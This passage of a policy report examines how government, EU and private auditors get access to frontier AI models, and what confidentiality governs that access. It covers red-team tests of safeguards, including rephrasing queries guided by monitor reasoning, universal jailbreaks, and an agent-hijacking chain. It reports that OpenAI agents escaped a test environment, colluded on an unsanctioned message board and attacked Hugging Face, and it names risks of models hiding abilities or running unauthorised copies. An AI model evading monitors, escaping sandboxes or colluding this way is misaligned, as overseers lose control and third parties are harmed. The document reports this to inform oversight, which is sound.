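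Only Korbak's account gives METR as the reason, so it would be wrong to say that all three were dismissed for leaking to METR. OpenAI's statements leave the connection unclear. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link it to METR. But the company told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

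Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed. Both sides may be partly right, because an employee can answer an auditor's question in good faith and still break a company rule about the document they used.

The dispute exposes a gap in audit contracts. An NDA between the developer and the auditor lets the auditor receive secrets, but each employee also has a confidentiality agreement with the developer. Employees take a personal risk if they share something the developer has not clearly authorised them to share. The US reporting laws give them little protection, because those laws do not list private auditors like METR as recipients.

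The dismissals can affect other employees regardless of who is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Before the dismissals, Charnock and colleagues had warned that staff might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places auditors could not access. An auditor with access to every system might then still not learn about a workaround that everyone on the team knows.

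The former employees also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors generally. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators, and in November it announced the first phase of its embedded assessments.

Developers can reduce the risk to employees before an audit starts. They can tell staff in writing that employees may discuss anything within the audit's scope, apart from a short list of exclusions, and name someone who will answer questions about unclear cases the same day. A company must still be able to discipline an employee who gives an auditor an unrelated trade secret, but if the complaint concerns contact with an auditor, someone outside the employee's management chain should review the evidence first. The contract could also require the developer to tell the auditors when it removes one of their contacts,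 and let them mention this in their report.

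## How the UK and US government institutes have arranged access

A private auditor keeps a developer's secrets mainly because a contract requires it. Government testers also risk prosecution if they leak some kinds of secrets, and may have access to buildings designed for classified work. The two best-documented government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and it appears as CAISSI in reports since October 2026.

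Neither institute can force a developer to give it access, and neither has published its access agreements. The table shows what is known about their tests of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Question | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| What access did it get? | Unreleased models, versions with safeguards removed, and the reasoning text of OpenAI's safety monitors | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
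| Where did testing run? | Not public | Agreements allow classified facilities, but the location of most tests is not public |
| Who did it? | For OpenAI's safeguards, specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity | CAISI's experts, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies |
| Did anyone log it? | OpenAI's system flagged suspicious queries, but who kept the full record is not public | Not public |
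| How long did it last? | Between three working days and eight days for some Claude models, and several months of repeated work with OpenAI | A week for each of two Claude models, but not public for most others |
| What secrecy duties applied? | UK law on officials, plus unpublished terms | The US Trade Secrets Act, plus unpublished terms |

### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

The UK began asking for access before it had an institute. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research, but he did not define "access". That September, the Financial Times reported that officials wanted to examine the models' inner workings. Anthropic had security concerns about transferring its weights and was exploring access through an API instead.

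At the AI safety summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several governments and leading developers backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. The plan was voluntary and did not specify which versions testers would receive, how long they would have access or how much of the internals they could see.

The vague wording soon caused disputes. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given UK AISI access before release, and that Google DeepMind had gone furthest toward doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to separate tests in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

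Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, UK AISI tested the model and shared the results with its US counterpart (Alder, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). The two institutes had agreed that April to work together.

The US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. NIST did not release the agreements. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

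The institutes published joint tests of two models that autumn, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October and OpenAI's o1. Both tests examined biological knowledge, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards that the US institute tested. o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison.

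The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources and might have found more with a longer test. The US team also had trouble getting o1 to use tools and format its answers correctly. It adapted its software, but acknowledged that better tools might improve o1's results. The 45% is therefore better read as a lower bound on o1's ability.

### Deeper cooperation in 2025

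By 2025, UK AISI was getting much more than early access to a finished product. In May of that year it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first for ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for a user, and later for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received. The table's right-hand column explains how each item can help a tester.

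| What OpenAI provided | How it can help |
|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" versions with some safeguards removed | Shows what the model can do when it does not refuse |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Finds faults while they are still cheap to fix |
| Internal rules on biological misuse | Shows which answers OpenAI meant to block |
| Reasoning text from the safety monitors | Explains why a monitor caught or missed an attack |
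| The option to switch off some protections | Tests one layer of defence at a time |

The monitors are separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. Suppose a monitor blocks a question, and its reasoning text gives the name of a particular virus as the reason. The tester can rephrase the question without the name and see whether the monitor still blocks it. Without the reasoning text, the tester would have to guess what triggered the block.

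OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so UK AISI could keep attacking after a real user would have lost access. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and the institute would attack again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to changes in the product and others to further training of the content filters.

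UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many questions. By the end, finding one that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably be noticed and banned while developing such a method. This is plausible for someone using one account, but less so for someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

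CAISI's best-documented test of a closed model also concerned ChatGPT Agent. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. Its team found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks the agent into following instructions in text it reads. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

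Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025. It gave the institutes prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with different levels of protection, internal documents and the scores its content filters assigned to each attempted attack. Testers can use the scores to see when a failed attack came close, which they can't learn from a refusal alone. NIST (2025) confirmed that work by CAISI and UK AISI had led to security improvements at both companies.

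None of these accounts describes a test that used a closed model's weights or activations. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, the institutes had grey-box access and some outside-the-box access, mainly to documents. They may have had deeper access in unpublished tests.

UK AISI has the skills for white-box work. Its staff examined model activations in the sandbagging game described earlier, but only on models that the institute and its partners had prepared. CAISI has worked with the weights of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download.

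The lack of white-box access probably mattered little for the 2025 safeguard tests, because the testers wanted to know whether dangerous answers reached users. It matters more when they measure a model's abilities, because a model may hide some of them, and fine-tuning can help expose this. Neither OpenAI nor NIST mentions fine-tuning in its account of government testing.

### Classified facilities and other agencies

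In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were updated and remained in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Reports on only a few of these evaluations are public.

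The agreements allow testing in classified environments. This helps when the test questions are secret, for example when officials check whether a model knows classified facts about nuclear weapons. The US nuclear security agency began such tests on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in 2024.

Classified testing may also change who holds the weights. A secret network normally has no connection to the internet, so testers on it cannot query a model on the developer's ordinary servers. Someone has to install a copy on approved machines, which may belong to the government or a contractor. A developer could therefore deny the testers white-box access and still have to rely on the government's computers to keep the weights secure. Outside auditing, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. NIST has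 not explained how CAISI's classified tests handle the weights.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. An expert on biological weapons can notice a danger that a software engineer would miss, but each additional agency adds people and computers that could leak information. A developer can ask for a list of named participants, as it would with a private auditor, but CAISI has not made public whether its agreements require one.

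### What officials must keep secret

The US agreements of 2024 were memorandums of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. A developer can therefore stop providing models, and the government probably cannot sue to get them. NIST can also sign cooperative research agreements, which are binding contracts. Federal law bars NIST from releasing confidential commercial information that a company supplies under such an agreement, and allows it to withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years.

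Even without the memorandums, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. For example, a CAISI employee who learned from a test how OpenAI's monitor recognises dangerous questions and told a friend at a competitor could be imprisoned for up to a year, fined and dismissed.

The Act is written for federal officers and employees, so it does not clearly cover a private contractor or someone who has left the government. For them, a developer would have to rely on contracts and ordinary trade secret law. The developer also cannot sue under the Act, since the Supreme Court held in 1979 that only the government can enforce it. A developer that learns of a planned release can ask a court to review the agency's decision, but this does not help after a leak.

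US agencies are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Its fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, commercial information generally qualifies if its owner keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. Another exemption covers classified information.

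A training document that OpenAI sends to CAISI would almost certainly qualify for the fourth exemption. CAISI's own test scores are a harder case, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. CAISI could still withhold the parts that would reveal the company's secrets, or the whole report if it is properly classified. None of these exemptions lets an agency withhold information from Congress, so a developer cannot assume its material will stay inside CAISI.

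UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants. They may not disclose official information without authority, and a developer can sue over a breach of confidence. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks a crime, but only in categories such as defence, intelligence and international relations. A leaked training recipe would not automatically fall into any of the Act's categories.

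The penalties are much higher if an official passes secrets to another country. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power.

| | US officials | UK officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial secrets | A crime to disclose | Usually a matter for discipline or a civil lawsuit |
| After leaving the job | The Trade Secrets Act appears to cover serving officials only | Duties continue |
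| Contractors | Not clearly covered by the Trade Secrets Act | Covered by the Official Secrets Act |
| Maximum prison term | One year under the Trade Secrets Act | Two years under the Official Secrets Act; 14 years for passing trade secrets to a foreign power |

The UK also has a freedom-of-information law. It exempts information that an outside party supplied in confidence, and officials don't have to weigh that exemption against the public interest in the usual way. They do for a separate exemption, which covers information whose release would harm commercial interests. An embarrassing test result would be easier to obtain if only the commercial exemption applied, so a developer has a reason to label everything it supplies as confidential.

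### The European Commission can demand access

The European Union can require developers to give access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work.

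The Commission may ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to include experiments on weights and activations, though the Act does not mention them in that passage. The Commission has to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for a request, and set a deadline. It may also appoint independent experts to do the work.

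A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

In the UK and the US, a developer can stop cooperating when a finding is embarrassing, which it can't simply do when it faces a penalty that large.

In return, the Act requires the people who receive the information to protect trade secrets and source code, request only what is strictly necessary, secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. Deletion would need careful handling in an audit, because the Commission may have to defend a finding in court long after the tests end.

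The power is less useful for catching problems before release, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models mainly concern models on the EU market. UK AISI and CAISI try to test earlier. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring its signatories to bring in independent external evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

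Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, sound information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk and the method, that access can include activations, gradients and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. On paper, the Code therefore gives private evaluators deeper access than UK AISI or CAISI is publicly known to have had with a closed model.

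The Code also has the clearest published rule on whether developers may study an auditor's tests. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluators' permission.

The Code exempts developers that searched early and found nobody qualified, as well as models at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Developers could interpret either exception too broadly. The Commission can question a doubtful use, but its own staff would then have to judge work that the Code meant independent experts to do.

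### The American framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that moved the centre of US government testing towards the intelligence agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable of them, both within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret US networks, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models" under the order, and NIST has only a consulting role.

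The order requires the framework to include protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, and intellectual property, measures against insider threats, and limits on use and disclosure. These address much the same losses that developers fear from any auditor, but the order does not specify what each protection should involve.

Under the order, access can last "up to 30 days" before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but those partners may get the model before the public does. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could offer three days and still take part. The EU's Code gives 20 working days as an example, which is 28 calendar days, so testers would need almost the whole window to match it.

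The White House finished its framework for voluntary tests of AI models by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. Testers can measure much of this capability by giving a model with weakened safeguards a simulated target to attack. The framework is less suited to the questions that most need white-box access, such as whether a model deceives its users or hides its abilities.

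On 4 August, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. Some of the main developers had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules".

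The framework was still unpublished on 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

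Keeping part of such a framework secret makes sense, because developers could game a known threshold and the test questions could help attackers. Neither risk justifies hiding the rules on how long access lasts, who sees the model and what happens to a developer's secrets afterwards. Publishing those rules would also help smaller developers that officials did not invite to the briefing.

*Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, a policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside could catch an error. The proposal would bring in research centres that the government funds and outside organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI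 developers. The centres would provide a second opinion without secrets being sent to many new places, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. But the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI lost much of its public role at about the same time. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a White House fight over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

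Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out in his letter that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order is ambiguous on this point, because the sentence about the director's decision may refer only to which models qualify.

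In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked about CAISI's leadership (Khanna, 2026). The administration had removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he became director in April, and Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic.

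His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

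Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, quotes critics who fear the administration could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

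An informal reporting line is hard for a developer to assess. The Trade Secrets Act also applies to White House staff, so a secret passed to them is still legally protected. But a developer that agreed to share test material with a technical institute may not have expected political advisers to see it. The access agreement could state which offices may receive raw results and which may receive only a summary.

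### The dispute over British testing

By 2026, the leading US developers had been giving UK AISI early access for about two years. That year, the White House asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US testing was done. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of the UK's pre-release tests.

The administration reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without offending the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Developers are allowed but not required to share, so UK AISI again relies on voluntary cooperation.

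The US government had some reason for caution, because UK AISI is part of a foreign government and British law governs who may see what the institute learns. If a model can find serious weaknesses in US computer systems, US officials may want to fix them before another country, even a close ally, can use the model.

The strength of this argument depends on what the British testers receive. If the model stays on the developer's servers and testers only send queries, a break-in at UK AISI could expose logins and test results, but not the weights, and the developer can cut off the testers' access at once. Copies of weights and detailed documents on safeguards are much harder to take back. The US could therefore have restricted those and still allowed remote testing.

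Withholding models from UK AISI until release also has disadvantages for developers. UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, and its work in 2025 led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. If it can start testing only after release, people may exploit a weakness before the institute finds it. When the two institutes test in parallel, they can also check each other's results. In the joint tests of 2024, they ran different exercises on the same model, which made it less likely that both would miss the same problem.

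A workable order would be for the US to test first for a few days if it suspects an exceptional cyber capability, and for UK AISI to join before the developer sets the release date. If the whole testing window is reserved for one government, the other may have little or no time left.

### Whether officials are the safest recipients

Developers have several reasons to prefer government testers to private ones. Officials do not sell competing models, and they can go to prison for some leaks that would bring a private auditor only a lawsuit. Many hold security clearances, and they can use classified facilities that no non-profit could afford. Governments also have information about weapons and foreign hackers that they will not share with private auditors, so only officials can run a good test on some questions.

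Legal penalties do little against accidents and break-ins, though. In 2022, a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, apparently believing that it covered about 150. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a weakness in Microsoft's email service to read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based.

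Storing many developers' secrets together makes a more attractive target for attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models could become a target. It also predicts that agencies will ask participating companies more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attacks on their own models. Testers can remember such information, so a classified network protects it less well than it protects weights.

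Governments may also use what they learn for purposes that private auditors don't have. The NSA breaks into networks as well as defending them, so it has a reason to study a model's hacking skills for its own use. The US government can also act against the developer. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, according to Forlini, effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Even if that was the right decision, a voluntary framework lets companies volunteer less, and they have a reason to do so if they expect a bad test result to delay a product.

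In 2026, CAISI stopped publishing because officials told it to, though nobody has reported that it leaked a developer's secrets. Its experience shows that a tester can keep developers' secrets while losing some of its independence from politics. This changes little for a developer worried only about theft. But a test whose results stay inside the government gives the public no check on the developer or on the officials who decide what to do about the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that even the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency.

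UK AISI publishes more, but it also depends on companies that can refuse it further access. The EU has stronger powers and a clear duty of confidentiality, but almost no record of using them together. Governments are probably the best recipients for classified test questions and for models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. The case for using them to check a company's public claims is weaker, because that work has to produce a report that outsiders can read.

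A law could bring the two roles closer together by requiring the institute to publish at least the name of the model tested, the level and length of access, and the main conclusion. The law could include a short list of reasons for withholding anything else. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but a change in White House policy could not stop publication altogether.

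## Auditors placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Government institutes and private auditors have mostly tested frontier models from outside, by querying a checkpoint through an API. That reveals little about how a developer uses its models in its own work. In an *embedded assessment*, auditors work within the developer's systems, usually in its offices, and can read internal documents and question staff. Anthropic hosted the first in March 2026. OpenAI followed in the summer, after a security incident, and announced agreements with four organisations in November.

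### METR's pilot at Anthropic

Frontier developers increasingly use AI agents for their own research and engineering, and run monitors to flag harmful actions by those agents. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors to see whether an agent could misbehave without being flagged. Charnock and colleagues report that the pilot found several previously unknown weaknesses.

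An audit this small could succeed because one missed attack proves that a monitor can fail. The audit covered only part of the system, so it could not show that Anthropic's monitoring as a whole was sound.

### The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI still let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who carried out the only external investigation.

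Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August, on seven questions agreed beforehand. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The investigators had very little time for an incident of this size. At eight hours a day, they had:

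3 people × 6 days × 8 hours × 60 minutes = 8,640 minutes

8,640 minutes ÷ 1,200 agents ≈ 7 minutes per agent

That leaves nothing for interviews or writing. The team therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. The team also had no direct access to relevant infrastructure data, so it relied on records OpenAI supplied.

The most damaging restriction barred investigators from querying the main model involved. They could read what the agents had written during the attack, but they could not repeat the situation with one detail changed. For example, they might have told the model how the evaluation was scored and checked whether it still tried to break in. If the attacks had stopped, curiosity about the scoring would have been a much better explanation. Without such an experiment, the finding about motive rests on an interpretation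 of transcripts. The finding that agents communicated with one another does not, because the messages are direct evidence of it.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. This limited how much of the investigators' reasoning readers could check, but not what the investigators learned.

### The case for putting auditors inside

Charnock and colleagues published the research organisation GovAI's case for embedded assessments on 21 September. They argue that many risks depend on a developer's live systems and working practices, which outsiders can't examine properly from files the company sends them. For instance, an auditor might read a policy requiring staff to review every serious alert and not know that the alerts go to an inbox nobody checks.

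Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint can come too late. External testers have often received only that checkpoint, shortly before release, but a model can cause harm inside the company long before then. It might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo points out that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

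Charnock and colleagues expect several further benefits:

- The developer can apply physical security controls that it cannot impose on a remote auditor.
- Auditors who can talk to staff and explore internal systems can follow up an unexpected finding more easily.
- They can find weaknesses before an incident exposes them.
- If an incident does happen, auditors who already know the systems and have agreed terms can start work sooner.

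The security benefit has a limit, because people in the building also come across more secrets by accident.

The proposal covers at least the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions that limit what those agents can do, and the alignment of models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. In each area, auditors would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This makes "employee-like access" a workable standard, since many employees see only a small part of a company and an auditor with an average employee's access might learn very little.

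Charnock and colleagues also discuss assessments scheduled by the developer, triggered by an incident, or carried out unannounced. An unannounced visit would make it harder for staff to tidy up a neglected system first. The audits at Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, and each began with terms the developer had accepted.

They recommend a way to escalate serious findings beyond management. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body, which could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI.

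The comparison with other industries is better evidence that on-site inspection is practical than that a voluntary version would be credible, because inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and meat processing have legal powers. There was also little evidence from AI, since only two pilots had taken place when the paper was written. Those pilots do show that a developer can let outsiders examine sensitive internal systems, and that a short visit can produce useful findings.

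Embedding also has a drawback for the wider field. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who have deep access with a larger group of auditors who have less access but more independence. The case for embedding is strongest for monitoring and permissions, because those exist only inside the company, and weakest for questions, such as fairness, that auditors can answer from outputs alone.

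### The promises of September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He presented them as key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support but did not make the same commitment.

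Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A public promise like this puts pressure on a company but gives an auditor no right to open a particular system, so the contracts had to settle access.

### Anthropic from October

METR had employee-level access at Anthropic from October. Its November report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. NPR describes the speedup in model development as significant. The report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own, and some people called for new regulation.

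This audit shows why access to a company can matter as much as access to a model. Testers with an API can measure how well a model writes code, but neither an API nor the full weights would show them how much of the company's research the model does, how often staff have to correct it, or which tasks still need a person. The useful access here was to the people and records around the model, which is called outside-the-box access.

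One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, a weakness in the arrangement that deeper access could not fix. A second evaluator without such ties could have checked the main conclusions.

Anthropic also named Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is Anthropic's commercial partner, so it has more to lose from a harsh finding than a non-profit with no other business with Anthropic. It could still do useful technical work, but METR's conclusions would carry more weight in a dispute over a public claim about Anthropic's safety, even after allowing for the job talks.

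### OpenAI's four auditors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company chose a different subject for each.

| Auditor | Main question | Access described in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff |
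| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing monitors miss? | Relevant checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents |

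In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well. METR will be able to sample relevant checkpoints from the run, which removes the main obstacle its investigators faced in the summer. It will also set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

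Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. That is a large audit by the standards of 2026. If all six work full time for 17 weeks, they will have:

6 people × 17 weeks × 5 days = 510 person-days

METR's pilot at Anthropic took about 15 person-days, and the Hugging Face investigation took 18. Apollo has time to do much more than either, if OpenAI gives it enough access.

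The Goodfire arrangement differs from the other three because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's tools may well find faults that nobody else would, but the arrangement resembles expert help more than an independent check.

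### Terms of the work

Transluce published the most detailed account of its terms. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. They can use some of their own software and tests on the available models. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce therefore has no fee to lose, but it has to pay for six weeks of skilled work from other funds, which a smaller organisation might not be able to afford. It still depends on OpenAI for the larger assessment that both sides intend to begin in early 2027. The details of that assessment are not final, so a critical first report could in principle affect them.

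OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, neither of which restricts the experiments auditors can run.

Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

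A public list of refusals poses little security risk to OpenAI, because Transluce can name a type of record without revealing its contents. The list also makes a narrow scope easier to judge. If an auditor asks for the alerts from ten training runs and receives those from two, a reader who knows this will treat "we found no serious misbehaviour" more cautiously than a reader who sees only the conclusion.

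Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to company executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the earlier steps are not enough. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

That gives the auditors a reader who can see the evidence and has reason to ask management about it. But the committee is part of the organisation under audit, and the pilot lasts only six weeks, so a ruling that takes three weeks would use up half of it. An agreed deadline for decisions, or an extension for time lost, would make the process more useful.

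### Talking to employees

OpenAI approves in advance which employees the Apollo team can speak to freely. NPR reports that if anyone else contacts the auditors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says auditors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

An auditor who learns that a particular engineer built a monitor can ask OpenAI to approve an interview, but may not know what to ask until the engineer has spoken. An engineer who wants to warn the auditors about that monitor cannot do so privately, because the company will learn of the contact early in the conversation.

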